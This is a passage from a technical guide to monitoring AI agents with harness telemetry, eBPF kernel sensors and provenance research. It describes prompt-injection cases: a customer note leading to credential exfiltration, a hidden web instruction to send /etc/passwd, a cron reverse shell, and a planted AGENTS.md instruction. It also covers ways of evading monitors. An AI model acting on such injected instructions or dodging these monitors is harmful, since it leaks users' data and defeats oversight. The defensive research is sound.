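Other software can do some of the translation by renaming fields. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, documents a way to rename them before they reach its service, and Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry's collector gained a tool for this in May 2026. But renaming a field doesn't change what its value means. Claude Code's count of input tokens excludes text that the model provider had cached, while OpenTelemetry's count includes it, so the two numbers can differ for the same request. Renaming also can't add details that the harness didn't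 record.

An update can also break a translation. Anthropic has withdrawn an event called `safety_event`, and Claude Code versions 2.1.312 and later don't send it, so an alert that depended on it would stop firing.

### What these records add and omit

In run B, a customer's note led the invoice agent's converter to send a credential file to an unfamiliar address. With full recording turned on, the harness's records would contain the most useful evidence of the cause. The note would be in the result of `read_table`, and the line the model copied from it would be in the arguments of `write_pdf`. Recording only the user's prompt would not be enough, because the instruction came from the table.

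The harness would have no record of the theft itself, because neither `make-pdf` nor the archive program reported to it.

Shell commands have the same limitation. The command `npm test` runs whatever tests the project's developers have defined, which may open hundreds of files and contact several servers. Elastic's record would contain the command but none of those steps. Elastic's count of file reads also covers only files the agent opened with Cursor's own tool, so a search for agents that read `.pem` files, which often hold private keys, could miss one that a script opened.

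Claude Code has a partial remedy. When tracing is on, it passes the trace's identifier to the shell commands it runs. Only programs written to read the identifier can add their own spans to that trace, so this works best for software the company writes itself. Kernel events also cover the other programs on the machine.

Like all self-reported records, a harness's records are only as trustworthy as the software and the host that emit them.

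The harness also doesn't record the work a remote tool does, only its reply. If the mail server accepts the invoice agent's message and later fails to deliver it, the record of `send_email` will still show success. To find the failure, Example Co would need the mail server's log.

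## What does eBPF collect from the kernel, and how?

In run B, `make-pdf` and the archive program sent nothing to the harness, but they still had to go through the kernel. On Linux, many collectors use eBPF to record these kernel operations.

eBPF once stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", after an older tool for selecting network packets. Before eBPF, according to *eBPF Documentation*, someone who wanted the kernel to record something new could persuade the kernel's developers to change it, then wait years for the new version to spread. Otherwise, they could write a kernel module, an add-on that can corrupt the kernel if it is faulty. An eBPF program is also an add-on, but the kernel checks it before running it and limits what it can do.

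### Loading a program

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, instructions that don't depend on the type of processor. The collector, an ordinary program outside the kernel, loads the bytecode with the `bpf` system call. Unless an administrator has relaxed the rules, the collector must run as root, the account with full control of the machine, or hold a specific privilege for loading eBPF programs.

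The kernel's verifier then examines every path the program could take and rejects the program if it might run forever, read memory out of bounds or use a variable that has no value yet. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* states that the verifier explores at most a million instructions and that a program has only 512 bytes of stack, its working memory. A Linux file path can be longer than 512 bytes, so a program that records full paths has to assemble its records outside the stack.

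The verifier protects the kernel from faulty programs, but *eBPF Documentation* states that it is not "a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". For example, *Hook points*, part of the manual for the open-source monitoring tool Tetragon, shows how to capture what people type into the `bash` shell. A company should therefore control who can load eBPF programs as carefully as it controls administrator accounts.

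Once a program passes the kernel's checks, the kernel translates its bytecode into the processor's instructions, so the program runs about as fast as the rest of the kernel. The collector then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel or in another program where it will run.

### From an event to a record

The kernel runs the eBPF program each time execution reaches the hook. If `make-pdf` opens a file, for example, the eBPF program can read the process ID, the user account and the file's path.

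The program can discard the event immediately instead of sending it to the collector. This saves processor time on a busy machine, which opens files constantly. Tetragon's *Filename access* gives a filter that keeps only accesses to `/etc/passwd`, the Linux list of user accounts, but whoever writes such a filter must know in advance which files matter.

For agents, Zheng and colleagues filter events by process lineage. Their program follows each new process and keeps only events from the agent and the processes that descend from it. On Example Co's machine, the filter would keep everything that `make-pdf` and the archive program did, expected or not, and drop the activity of the other finance programs.

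If the event passes the filter, the program reserves space for a record in a ring buffer, which is memory it shares with the collector. The program then fills in the record and marks it as ready. The collector reads the record, adds any context it has and sends the result to storage.

The BPF ring buffer has a fixed size. If it is full, an attempt to reserve space for a new record fails without waiting, according to *BPF ring buffer* in the Linux kernel documentation. The monitored program therefore keeps running under heavy load, but the collector loses records. A larger buffer reduces the losses but uses more memory. A collector should count failed reservations so that a reviewer knows when records are missing.

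Ring buffers also keep events in order. The older perf buffer mechanism uses a separate buffer for each processor core, so the collector can receive a process's exit before its start if the two happened on different cores. All the cores can share one ring buffer, which delivers records in the order in which programs reserved space for them. Ring buffers require Linux 5.8 or later, according to rahalkar.dev's *eBPF for Security Monitoring*.

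### Four kinds of hook

The choice of hook determines what the eBPF program can see and how easily a software update can break it.

| Hook | Where it runs | What it can see | What can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | A point that kernel developers marked for tracing | System calls, process starts and exits, and network packets, with listed fields | A kernel update, less often than for kprobes |
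| Kprobe | Almost any function in the kernel | The function's arguments and return value | Any kernel update |
| Uprobe | A function in an ordinary program or library | Data inside that program, including text it has not yet encrypted | Any update to that program or library |
| Security-module hook | A point where the kernel asks its security modules whether to allow an action | The action and its target, such as a file | A kernel update, or a kernel without this feature turned on |

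Sources disagree about whether tracepoints are stable. The Tetragon project describes them as stable across kernel versions, and slides from Isovalent (2024), the company behind Tetragon, call them a "guaranteed stable ABI", meaning an interface that developers promise not to change. The Linux kernel documentation says there is no such guarantee and that tracepoints can change and break programs that use them. Relying on their stability is risky for a company because the kernel's developers control tracepoints and have not promised to keep them unchanged.

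Tracepoints do seem to break less often in practice. *Another attempt to address the tracepoint ABI problem* (SelaLWN, 2017), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, reports that several tools in a large eBPF collection broke over 18 months because functions they reached through kprobes changed, while tracepoints caused much less trouble. This is only one old report, but Isovalent also recommends tracepoints where they exist.

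Some kprobe failures are easier to notice than others. If a developer renames a kernel function, the eBPF program can't attach and the collector reports an error. If a developer changes the function's arguments, the program may still attach but read the wrong value and send the collector meaningless data. CO-RE ("compile once, run everywhere") lets a program adapt to changes in the layout of the kernel's data, but it can't replace a function that no longer exists.

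Hooks deeper in the kernel can record file access more reliably than hooks on system calls. When a system call begins, the path is still in the calling program's memory, where that program could change it. Isovalent therefore attaches a kprobe to `security_file_permission`, which uses the kernel's own description of the file. This function runs on every file access, so Isovalent warns against using an unfiltered version of the hook in production.

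Security-module hooks can also block an action. *LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes using them for both access control and auditing. Example Co could use one of these hooks to record and block an attempt by `make-pdf` to start another program.

### One command, event by event

Suppose the harness, process 412, starts `make-pdf` through a shell by running `sh -c "make-pdf /srv/invoices/2026-10-05.pdf"`. The shell is an extra program that the earlier description of run B didn't include. A collector that covered process, file and network events would record these main steps, each with a time.

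| Event | Process | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| `fork` | 412, the harness | New process 418 |
| `execve` | 418 | Program `/bin/sh`, arguments, working folder, user account, parent 412 |
| `execve` | 418 | Program `/usr/bin/make-pdf`, arguments, working folder, user account |
| `fork` | 418 | New process 419 |
| `execve` | 419 | The archive program, arguments, working folder, user account, parent 418 |
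| `openat` | 419 | Path of the credential file, opened for reading |
| `openat` | 419 | Path of the archive, opened for writing |
| `exit` | 419 | Return code 0, meaning success |
| `openat` | 418 | Path of the archive, opened for reading |
| `connect` | 418 | Address 203.0.113.50, port 443 |
| `openat` | 418 | Path of the invoice, opened for writing |
| `exit` | 418 | Return code 0 |

Process 418 appears first as the shell and then as `make-pdf`, because a shell with only one command to run can replace itself with that command. Linux also reuses the numbers of processes that have ended, so a process number alone is not enough to identify a program.

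Tetragon solves this by giving each program start its own identifier, `exec_id`. In an example from its manual, `bash` runs `curl`, a program that fetches web pages. Both have process number 52699, but their `exec_id` values differ. Each value encodes the machine's name, a time and the process number. The record for `curl` also contains the `exec_id` of `bash`, so a reviewer can trace the chain of programs back from `curl`.

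The same example shows why exit events are useful. `curl` connected to 104.198.14.52, which on its own would suggest that it fetched the page. But it then exited with code 60, which is `curl`'s code for failing to verify the server's certificate.

Whether a collector hooks the start or the end of a call also affects what it records. The sample code from rahalkar.dev records a file open as the call begins, before the kernel has decided whether to allow it, so the invoice agent's daily attempt to open a forbidden font folder would look like a successful one. Its connection monitor runs when the kernel's connection function returns but discards failures, so a failed connection would leave no record. To record outcomes, a collector has to capture the return value as well as the request.

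No product records all these events by default. Tetragon records only process starts and exits unless it is configured to record more, according to *Process lifecycle*. On Example Co's machine, this would be enough to distinguish run B from run A. To learn where the archive went, the company would need to add a network policy. It would also need a file policy that included the credential file, because Tetragon's sample policy covers only standard sensitive files such as `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps encrypted passwords.

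### Containers and Kubernetes pods

The invoice agent runs directly on a virtual machine, but many companies run agents in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system and network. Containers on the same machine normally share its kernel, so a single collector can cover all of them. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, groups the containers into units called pods.

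The kernel does not track pods, so the collector has to add this information. Linux normally places a container's processes in a control group, which an eBPF program can read. The collector can then match the control group to a container and find the pod in Kubernetes' records.

In Tetragon's `curl` example, the record of the program's start includes the pod's name (`xwing`), namespace and labels. It also includes the container's name, identifier and image, which is the package of files from which Kubernetes created the container.

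This could help when programs share a service account. If Example Co ran the invoice agent and the two other programs that use `billing-jobs` in separate pods, a reviewer could tell them apart in the kernel records even though they use the same cloud identity. If all three ran in one container, they would have the same pod name, and the reviewer would have to rely on process lineage.

### Reading the agent's traffic before encryption

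A collector that watches network traffic in the kernel usually can't read what an agent sends to its model. The agent encrypts the text with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, before passing it to the kernel. A uprobe can read the text before it is encrypted, inside the agent's own process.

In OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, the function `SSL_write` receives readable text and encrypts it, and `SSL_read` returns text after decrypting it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches uprobes to both functions, so it can record requests to the model and the model's replies without changing the agent.

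If Example Co did the same in run B, it would capture the customer's note as it was sent to the model and the `write_pdf` call in the reply, even if the harness logged neither.

But the method depends on how the developer built the agent. A uprobe attaches to a function in a particular file. Many programs on a Linux machine use the same copy of OpenSSL, stored in a file called `libssl.so`, so one probe can cover them all. Other programs use a TLS library compiled into their own program file, so a probe on `libssl.so` would attach successfully but record nothing from them. According to Zheng and colleagues, these include Claude Code, Google's Gemini command-line agent and programs built on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser.

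AgentSight works around this by finding the agent's program file and attaching the probe there. If an update moves the function, the collector has to find it again. An agent written in Go normally uses the TLS code in Go's standard library, which has no `SSL_write`, so it would need a different probe. Java also has its own TLS code, which is harder to probe because Java normally translates it into machine instructions while the program runs, so those instructions have no fixed place in a file.

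The captured text may also be incomplete. Bao and colleagues limit each record to about 128 KiB and mark the ones they shorten. Requests late in a long coding session can exceed this limit because each one contains the whole conversation.

Zheng and colleagues advise users to treat the captured data as sensitive because it can include prompts, replies and request headers. The headers often contain the secret key the agent uses to identify itself to the model provider, so the collector should remove the key before storing the record.

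### Falco, Tetragon and Tracee

Falco and Tracee are well-known open-source tools that collect these events. Falco checks system calls and other events against a set of rules and raises an alert when one matches. A standard use is detecting when someone starts a shell inside a container. Tracee, from the security company Aqua Security, records system activity for investigations and checks it for suspicious patterns.

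Tetragon does more of the work inside the kernel, where a policy can filter events and kill a process before a system call finishes. For run B, a policy could stop `make-pdf` when it tried to open the credential file. A mistake in the policy could also stop the daily invoice, so it would be sensible to record matches for a while before blocking anything.

These products were designed for ordinary software and, like other kernel-level tools, don't record what an agent was trying to do. A rule could still flag any archive program started by `make-pdf`, because the invoice job never needs one. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a coding agent, which may have good reasons to create an archive.

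### The Linux audit system, Windows and macOS

Linux had an audit system before eBPF. An administrator gives it rules, such as "record every `execve`" or "record every write to this file". The kernel sends matching events to a program called `auditd`, which writes them to a log. One event usually produces several records, including one for the system call and one for each file path, linked by a shared serial number.

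The audit system can record many of the same process, file and network events. It is available on most Linux distributions and may be enough for a company with a few machines and a short list of files to watch. It also records a login identity, which processes keep even if they switch to another account. Tetragon includes this identity in its records as `auid`. Unlike eBPF, the audit system doesn't let an administrator load custom programs into the kernel, and its records don't include the names of Kubernetes pods.

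rahalkar.dev criticises `auditd` for its high overhead and because root can disable it. The post gives no measurements for the first claim, and the cost depends heavily on the rules. The second is true of eBPF as well, as the post acknowledges further on.

On Windows, programs can receive kernel events about processes, files and network connections through Event Tracing for Windows. Microsoft's free tool Sysmon writes selected events of these kinds to the Windows event log, including process starts with their full command lines. The standard Windows security log can also record process starts, but it includes the command line only if an administrator enables command-line logging. Microsoft also develops a version of eBPF for Windows, but a Linux collector won't run on it unchanged because the Windows kernel has different functions and hooks.

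On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework sends approved security programs events about processes and files, and it holds some actions until the program allows or denies them. Developers need Apple's permission to distribute software that uses the framework, and products typically use a separate one to monitor network connections. A company whose programmers run coding agents on Macs therefore can't use its Linux collector there.

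### What a sensor on one machine can miss

A kernel sensor observes only the machine it runs on. When the invoice agent reads the `charges` table, the sensor records a connection to BigQuery but not the query. The connection could look the same if the agent deleted the table, so Example Co would need BigQuery's log to tell the difference.

The same limit applies when an agent uses a tool on another company's server or starts a job on a machine without a sensor. Customers often can't install a sensor where a cloud provider controls the kernel, as in many services that run code without giving the customer a virtual machine.

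Connection events usually don't include the website's name. In Tetragon's example, a reviewer can tell that `curl` was trying to reach `ebpf.io` only because someone typed that name in the command. Looking up the address later may not identify the site, because many websites can share one address, particularly at large hosting companies. A collector can also record the lookups that programs make to turn names into addresses, but it then has to match each lookup to a connection.

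Tetragon can also attribute network activity to the wrong process. The kernel often handles network traffic separately from the process that caused it, so Tetragon keeps a table of which process created each connection. If many connections open in a short time, the table fills up and old entries disappear. When two processes share a connection, Tetragon attributes all of the connection's activity to the process that created it. If the harness opened a connection and a child process used it, the child's traffic would be recorded under the harness.

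A collector can record the data that a program writes to a file as well as the file's name. Tetragon keeps at most 4,096 bytes of each write by default, and an optional setting raises this limit to 327,360 bytes on newer kernels.

All these records depend on an intact kernel. Someone with root access can turn the monitoring off, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof". Existing sensors are also known to miss some events, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that nothing happened.

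Example Co should therefore run the invoice agent under an account without root access and give only the collector the privileges it needs. It should also send the records, as they arrive, to another machine where the agent's account can't change them. That machine can raise an alert if the records stop.

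## How are kernel events traced back to the agent's instructions?

When the archive program in run B opened the credential file, a kernel collector could record the path, the time and the process number, 419. The record would not show which of the model's replies led to the event. Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs* lists the details Falco can attach to an event, including the process's command line, working folder and ancestors. None of the process fields records a tool call, because tool calls exist only in the harness.

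Without a link between a kernel event and the agent's instructions, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the event was part of the task. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file, either because the user asked it to or because a retrieved document contained a planted instruction. To tell which, a reviewer has to find the model response that led to the deletion, then read the conversation around it.

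Tracing kernel events back to instructions is fairly easy for the invoice agent, because only one of its three tool calls starts a program. It is harder for a coding agent, which can make dozens of tool calls in an hour, some at the same time, and can start hundreds of processes with one command.

### Matching by lineage, time and arguments

AgentSight, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, collects the agent's decrypted messages to and from its model, along with kernel events from the agent and its descendants. A program outside the kernel then links the two using three signals:

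- Process lineage connects each event to the agent.
- Timing connects a model response to actions that follow it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the system calls that come after it.

In run B, the harness would start `make-pdf` moments after the model's reply, and the PDF's name would appear in both the reply and the program's arguments. The archive program descends from `make-pdf`, so lineage would connect it to the same reply. If the line the model copied from the customer's note named the credential file, the file's path would match too.

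None of these signals is enough alone. Lineage can link an event to an agent but not to a particular response, because one harness process handles every response. Timing is ambiguous when several tool calls run at once, and many commands outlast the time window. For example, compiling a code repository took about 92 seconds in Zheng and colleagues' performance test. Argument matching misses any name that a program chooses for itself, such as the name of a compiler's temporary file.

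The signals can partly compensate for one another. Timing could connect the compile command to a response, and lineage could connect the compiler's later steps to that command. These links are still inferences, and Zheng and colleagues don't measure how many are wrong, so their claim that the combination "definitively" establishes what caused each action is too strong.

AgentSight then sends the merged trace to a second model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written explanation and a confidence score. This model runs separately from the agent, so a slow answer doesn't delay the agent, but a warning may come after the damage is done.

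### The hidden-instruction test

To test AgentSight on an attack, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read the system file `/etc/passwd` and sent the contents to a collection server, using a command that the attacker had disguised as a build step.

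AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. A reviewer with only the kernel events would have seen the file read and the connection, but would not have had the stated goal to compare them with.

This single case study doesn't give a detection rate. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the second model scored harmless builds, which also download files and contact unfamiliar servers. They also don't test an attacker who writes instructions aimed at both models. The hidden instruction can end up in the trace, so an attacker could use it to tell any reviewer that the upload was authorised.

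Zheng and colleagues' other two case studies concern faults. In one, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the repeated error as the cause. In the other, six coding agents worked on one project, and the 3,153 merged events showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

The version of AgentSight that Zheng and colleagues have since released can export captured model calls as OpenTelemetry spans, so a company could store them alongside records from its harnesses.

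### A job that runs after the agent has exited

Bao and colleagues describe an attack that defeats AgentSight's matching. It uses cron, a Linux program that runs the commands in a list, called a crontab, at set times.

1. An attacker asks an agent to install an hourly job.
2. The agent writes a script, `payload.sh`, and adds a line to the crontab to run it. The agent then exits.
3. An hour later, cron reads the crontab and starts a shell, which runs the script.
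4. The script opens a reverse shell, which is a connection to the attacker's machine through which the attacker can send commands.

Cron is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards the events in steps 3 and 4 before matching. Even if AgentSight collected events from the whole machine, lineage and timing would not link these events to the agent, because cron has a different parent and the hour's delay is thousands of times longer than the matching window. Argument matching could find `payload.sh` in both the model's reply and cron's command. But that wouldn't prove that cron ran the agent's version of the script, because another program could have replaced it during the hour.

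### Labels that travel with files

Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, labels each model interaction and passes the label on through whatever the agent touches. An eBPF program scans the agent's decrypted traffic for text that marks a prompt. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the program gives the sending thread a new number, called a `chain_id`. Other eBPF programs copy this label whenever one of the following events occurs.

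| Event | System call | What AgentLoupe does |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another | `fork` or `clone` | Gives the child the same label |
| A labelled process writes to a file | `write` | Stores the label for that file |
| A process opens a labelled file | `openat` | Gives the process the file's label |
| A process runs a labelled file | `execve` | Gives the process the file's label |
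| A labelled process uses a network socket | `connect` or `sendmsg` | Stores the label for that socket |
| A process receives data from a labelled socket | `recvmsg` | Gives the process the socket's label |

AgentLoupe identifies a file by its inode, the kernel's record of the file, rather than by its name. It keeps the labels in tables in the kernel's memory, so neither the agent nor the programs it starts need any changes.

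In the cron attack, `payload.sh` received the label when the agent wrote it. Cron's process picked up the label when it opened and ran the script, and passed it to the network connection. The label stayed with the file, so the hour's delay did not affect the trace. Bao and colleagues' test produced 165 log entries covering five model interactions, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the interaction that had produced the script.

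The other test involved two sessions of a coding agent. In the first, the agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. The instruction was for later agents to respond to an ordinary request by running a shell command that printed "hacked". In the second session, a user made an ordinary request and the agent silently ran the command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

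A label shows which model interaction led to an event, but not whether the user wanted it. An agent that schedules a harmless backup job would leave the same kind of trail through cron. Like Zheng and colleagues, Bao and colleagues therefore have another model review the trace. That model flagged both attacks, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

### When labels spread too far or stop short

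Labels can spread until they no longer distinguish anything, a problem researchers call dependency explosion. Suppose a backup program at Example Co opens the invoice agent's PDF. Under the basic rules, the backup program would take the PDF's label and pass it to every file it wrote afterwards. Any program that opened one of those files would take the label too.

AgentLoupe limits how labels spread. Each independent prompt starts a new label, and a separate record points to the old one, so two tasks stay separate even if one reads the other's file. A label can't replace a newer one or one from another session. AgentLoupe still records the transfers it blocks, so a reviewer can follow those links.

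The backup program never sends a prompt, so it would never start a new label. Users can also exclude known sources of noise or set labels to expire. But labels that expire after one day would miss a job that an agent scheduled for the following week.

Labels can also fail to spread when they should. A program can map a file into memory and change its contents there without calling `write`. Bao and colleagues' list of system calls doesn't cover this route. The labels also belong to one machine's kernel, so they don't carry over when an agent copies a file to another machine.

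Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe adds a wrong link or misses a real one. Their evidence that it works comes from the two case studies above. They call for tests on more kinds of agent and on real attacks, and leave a side-by-side comparison on such attacks to future work. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both cases is therefore based on AgentSight's design, although for the cron attack that design strongly supports the claim.

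### Tracking files without reading prompts

A simpler label shows only that an agent influenced a process or file. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a label and doesn't read the agent's conversation. This avoids collecting sensitive prompts, but the label doesn't show a reviewer which instruction led to an event.

Agent-Warden marks the agent's main process at the start and then applies four rules. A child process inherits its parent's mark. A marked process marks any ordinary file it writes to, and a marked file marks any process that reads it. When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked as well.

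Cui and colleagues express the rules in Boolean algebra, where every value is 0 or 1. Let τ be a row of values with one position for each process and file, containing 1 if it has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. An event that carries influence from a source to a destination is a matrix C, with a 1 in the source's row and the destination's column and 0 everywhere else. The marks after the event are:

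τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. After each event, the destination has a mark if either it or the source had that mark before. No event in this model removes a mark, so a process or file keeps every mark it receives for as long as it remains in the kernel's memory.

In Cui and colleagues' test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script later read it. Agent-Warden linked the monitoring script to the agent in all 30 runs for every combination of two ways of storing the marks and two types of processor. Langfuse, which records what instrumented applications report about themselves, could not make the link because the monitoring script reported nothing to it. Every run repeated the same prepared scenario, so the results show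 that the mechanism works consistently but not how it would perform on varied activity.

The rule for exiting processes is deliberately broad and marks the parent even if the parent never uses the child's output. If the parent has already exited, Linux can assign the child to another process, such as `systemd`, which starts and manages services on many Linux machines. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that `systemd` may then be marked by mistake. Under the inheritance rule, every service it started afterwards would also be marked.

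Agent-Warden also loses its marks when the machine restarts, and it can lose a file's mark when the kernel runs short of memory. It doesn't yet follow network connections, so in run B it could link the archive to the agent but not show where `make-pdf` sent it.

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links an event to the agent | Lineage, timing and arguments | A numbered label for each model interaction | One mark for the agent's influence |
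| Reads the agent's conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can link a file to an unrelated program that uses it later | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can identify the model response | Yes, by inference | Yes, from the label | No |

### Earlier research on provenance

AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden both build on research into provenance, the history of how data came to be as it is. In a provenance graph, points represent processes and files, and arrows represent the events that connect them, such as a process writing a file. An investigator can follow the arrows back from a damaged file to find what caused the damage, or forward from a suspicious program to find what else it affected. *Minos* (2026) describes a system that uses several language-model agents to search these graphs backwards, and tests it on 14 attack scenarios.

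"Whole-system" provenance covers the entire machine instead of one application. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which collects this history through Linux's security-module hooks and lets users limit what it captures. Earlier systems usually logged events first, then worked out their order and built a provenance graph from the log. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) extends CamFlow to build the graph inside the kernel as events happen, and to track individual threads instead of whole processes.

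Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, three systems from 2005 to 2007, used labels to control what programs did as well as record it. They passed labels between programs and could block an action that broke a rule. Bao and colleagues argue that blocking by label is a poor fit for agents, because whether an agent should write to the crontab, for example, depends on what the user asked for.

The AgentLoupe paper also points out that these older graphs can connect the cron job to the agent but treat the agent's whole session as a single node. A session may contain hundreds of instructions, so this narrows the search but doesn't identify which instruction led to the job. AgentLoupe's main addition is to start a new label with each independent prompt.

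Even so, a correct link to a model interaction does not show which part of the prompt influenced the model. In run B, the link would not distinguish the customer's note from the rest of the prompt. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents. Its records link a model call to the tools and system operations that followed, but the paper does not claim that they show why the model chose them. It contrasts this approach with AttriGuard, a system that replays the agent's steps under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text.

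### Passing an identifier from the harness

A company that controls its harness may not need any of these systems. On Linux, a process can receive environment variables, named pieces of text that its child processes normally inherit, when it starts. If the harness puts an identifier in one of these variables, a kernel collector can read it from the programs that a tool call starts.

The trace identifier that Claude Code passes to shell commands can link kernel events to the agent's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the identifier is passed in the `TRACEPARENT` environment variable, which carries the context of the current tool execution. A kernel collector can read this variable even if the program ignores it. Falco can include a named environment variable with an event, and an experimental field searches up to 20 levels of ancestor processes for it. Elastic's *capture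 environment variables* describes a similar option that attaches chosen variables to process events.

Pi, another coding agent, gives its shell commands a session identifier called `PI_SESSION_ID`, which is enough to separate two agents that share a service account on one machine. But to link an event to a particular instruction, the identifier has to change with each tool call, as the one in `TRACEPARENT` does.

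For the invoice agent, Example Co could have the harness set a new identifier each time it starts `make-pdf`. The archive program would inherit the identifier, so a reviewer could trace its attempt to open the credential file back to the `write_pdf` call. If the harness also recorded the call's arguments, the reviewer could find the line from the customer's note. This would solve the problem in run B without decrypting traffic or using a second model to infer the connection.

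The method is less reliable where the harness doesn't start a new process for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* advises programs to read these variables when they start, so a tool server that stays running between calls would need to receive each new identifier in the request and pass it to any program it starts. If Claude Code reaches its model through a company's own proxy, an administrator also has to turn on forwarding of trace identifiers to MCP servers and shell commands.

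An identifier in an environment variable is also easy to remove or change. A hijacked command could start another program with an empty environment, or give it an identifier from a different tool call. Process lineage can expose some of these changes, because the program would still descend from the original command. OpenTelemetry warns that other users or processes with the right permissions may read the variables, so the identifier should not contain passwords or other sensitive data.

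Cron would not inherit the identifier, so this method alone would not link the later connection to the agent. But if the collector recorded file writes, its record of the agent's command writing `payload.sh` would include the identifier. An investigator who found the reverse shell could look up which process had last written the script and find the identifier in that record. This is slower than following an AgentLoupe label, and it works only if the company has kept the file-write records since the agent created the job.

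## How is unusual behaviour detected in these records?

To detect unusual behaviour, a detector needs something to compare the run with, such as a list of forbidden actions, a baseline from earlier runs or the task the user set. Tracing an event back to an instruction doesn't show whether the event was usual for the agent. Researchers were already building baselines from system calls in the 1990s.

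### Profiling a program by its system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) observed that a complex program will probably make a new overall series of system calls each time it runs, but that the same short sequences recur. Their method records the short sequences from normal runs, then counts the unfamiliar ones in a later run. It ignores each call's arguments, such as file names.

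The 1996 version recorded which calls could follow each other within a short distance. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji instead stored exact sequences of ten calls. The same method works with sequences of three, which are easier to follow.

Suppose `make-pdf`, the converter that Example Co's invoice agent uses, makes only six system calls on a usual morning:

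`openat, read, close, openat, write, close`

It opens, reads and closes a template, then opens, writes and closes the invoice. Moving a window three calls wide along this series gives four sequences, which form the baseline:

- `openat, read, close`
- `read, close, openat`
- `close, openat, write`
- `openat, write, close`

In run B, `make-pdf` also starts an archive program, which requires a `fork`. If that were the only change, the series would be:

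`openat, read, close, fork, openat, write, close`

This gives five sequences. The first and last are in the baseline, but the three that contain the single extra call, `fork`, are not, so 60% of the sequences are unfamiliar.

If `make-pdf` had opened the credential file instead of the template, the series of calls would have been the same as usual and the detector would have found no mismatches. The kernel's record would contain the file's path, but this method doesn't use paths.

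Forrest and colleagues tested their version mainly on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email on Unix machines. They sent it 112 test messages that varied in length, content and handling, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. About 1,500 patterns were enough to describe these calls. Roughly 5% to 32% of the patterns from other common programs were not in this baseline. The method also detected several known attacks on `sendmail` and on the printing program `lpr`.

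Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour, much as a reviewer of an agent has to distinguish usual actions from permitted ones. A program that runs out of disk space may follow an error-handling path that its developers wrote for that situation. The path is legal, but Hofmeyr and colleagues want the detector to report it because something has gone wrong.

### Why agents strain the method

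Forrest and colleagues chose system programs because these do a limited range of things and change little over time. The behaviour of human users varies much more. An agent is a program, but its work can vary as much as a person's. The harness may make similar system calls in every run, but a coding agent may write and run a new script each time, and there is no history of that script's system calls.

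Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* that an agent may follow different paths even when the input, model and instructions are the same.

A baseline also goes out of date. Forrest and colleagues' baselines each applied to one type of machine, one software version and configuration, and one pattern of use. An agent's baseline depends on its model, standing instructions and tools as well. If a new model made the invoice agent reopen each PDF to check it, the extra file access would be harmless but would not match the baseline.

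The method still suits the fixed programs that an agent uses, such as `make-pdf`, which does one job and whose code stays the same when the model changes. `lpr`, a smaller program than `sendmail`, needed only 534 patterns.

### Fixed rules

A rule specifies behaviour that should always raise an alert, such as `make-pdf` starting another program. It needs no history, so it works on an agent's first day, and a reviewer can easily see why it fired.

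Rules detect only the behaviour their writers anticipated. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that trying to write a complete set takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

A strict rule can also flag harmless runs. To label their data, Pathak and colleagues counted a run as anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once. Under this rule, the invoice agent would trigger an alert whenever it repeated a read that had timed out. Example Co could allow one repeat, but a hijacked agent could then use the extra read to fetch other rows.

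### Baselines and rarity scores

A simple baseline records only whether something has happened before, while a more detailed one also records how often. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared these two approaches, among others, for sequences of system calls in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*.

The same idea works for network connections. One common way to score how rare a destination is uses this formula:

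score = −ln((count + 1) / (N + V))

N is the number of connections in the baseline, V is the number of destination categories, and count is the number of baseline connections to the category being scored. The fraction estimates the probability of that category, and the negative logarithm turns a small probability into a high score. Without the added 1, a category with no connections would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. Adding V to the denominator makes the category probabilities sum to 1.

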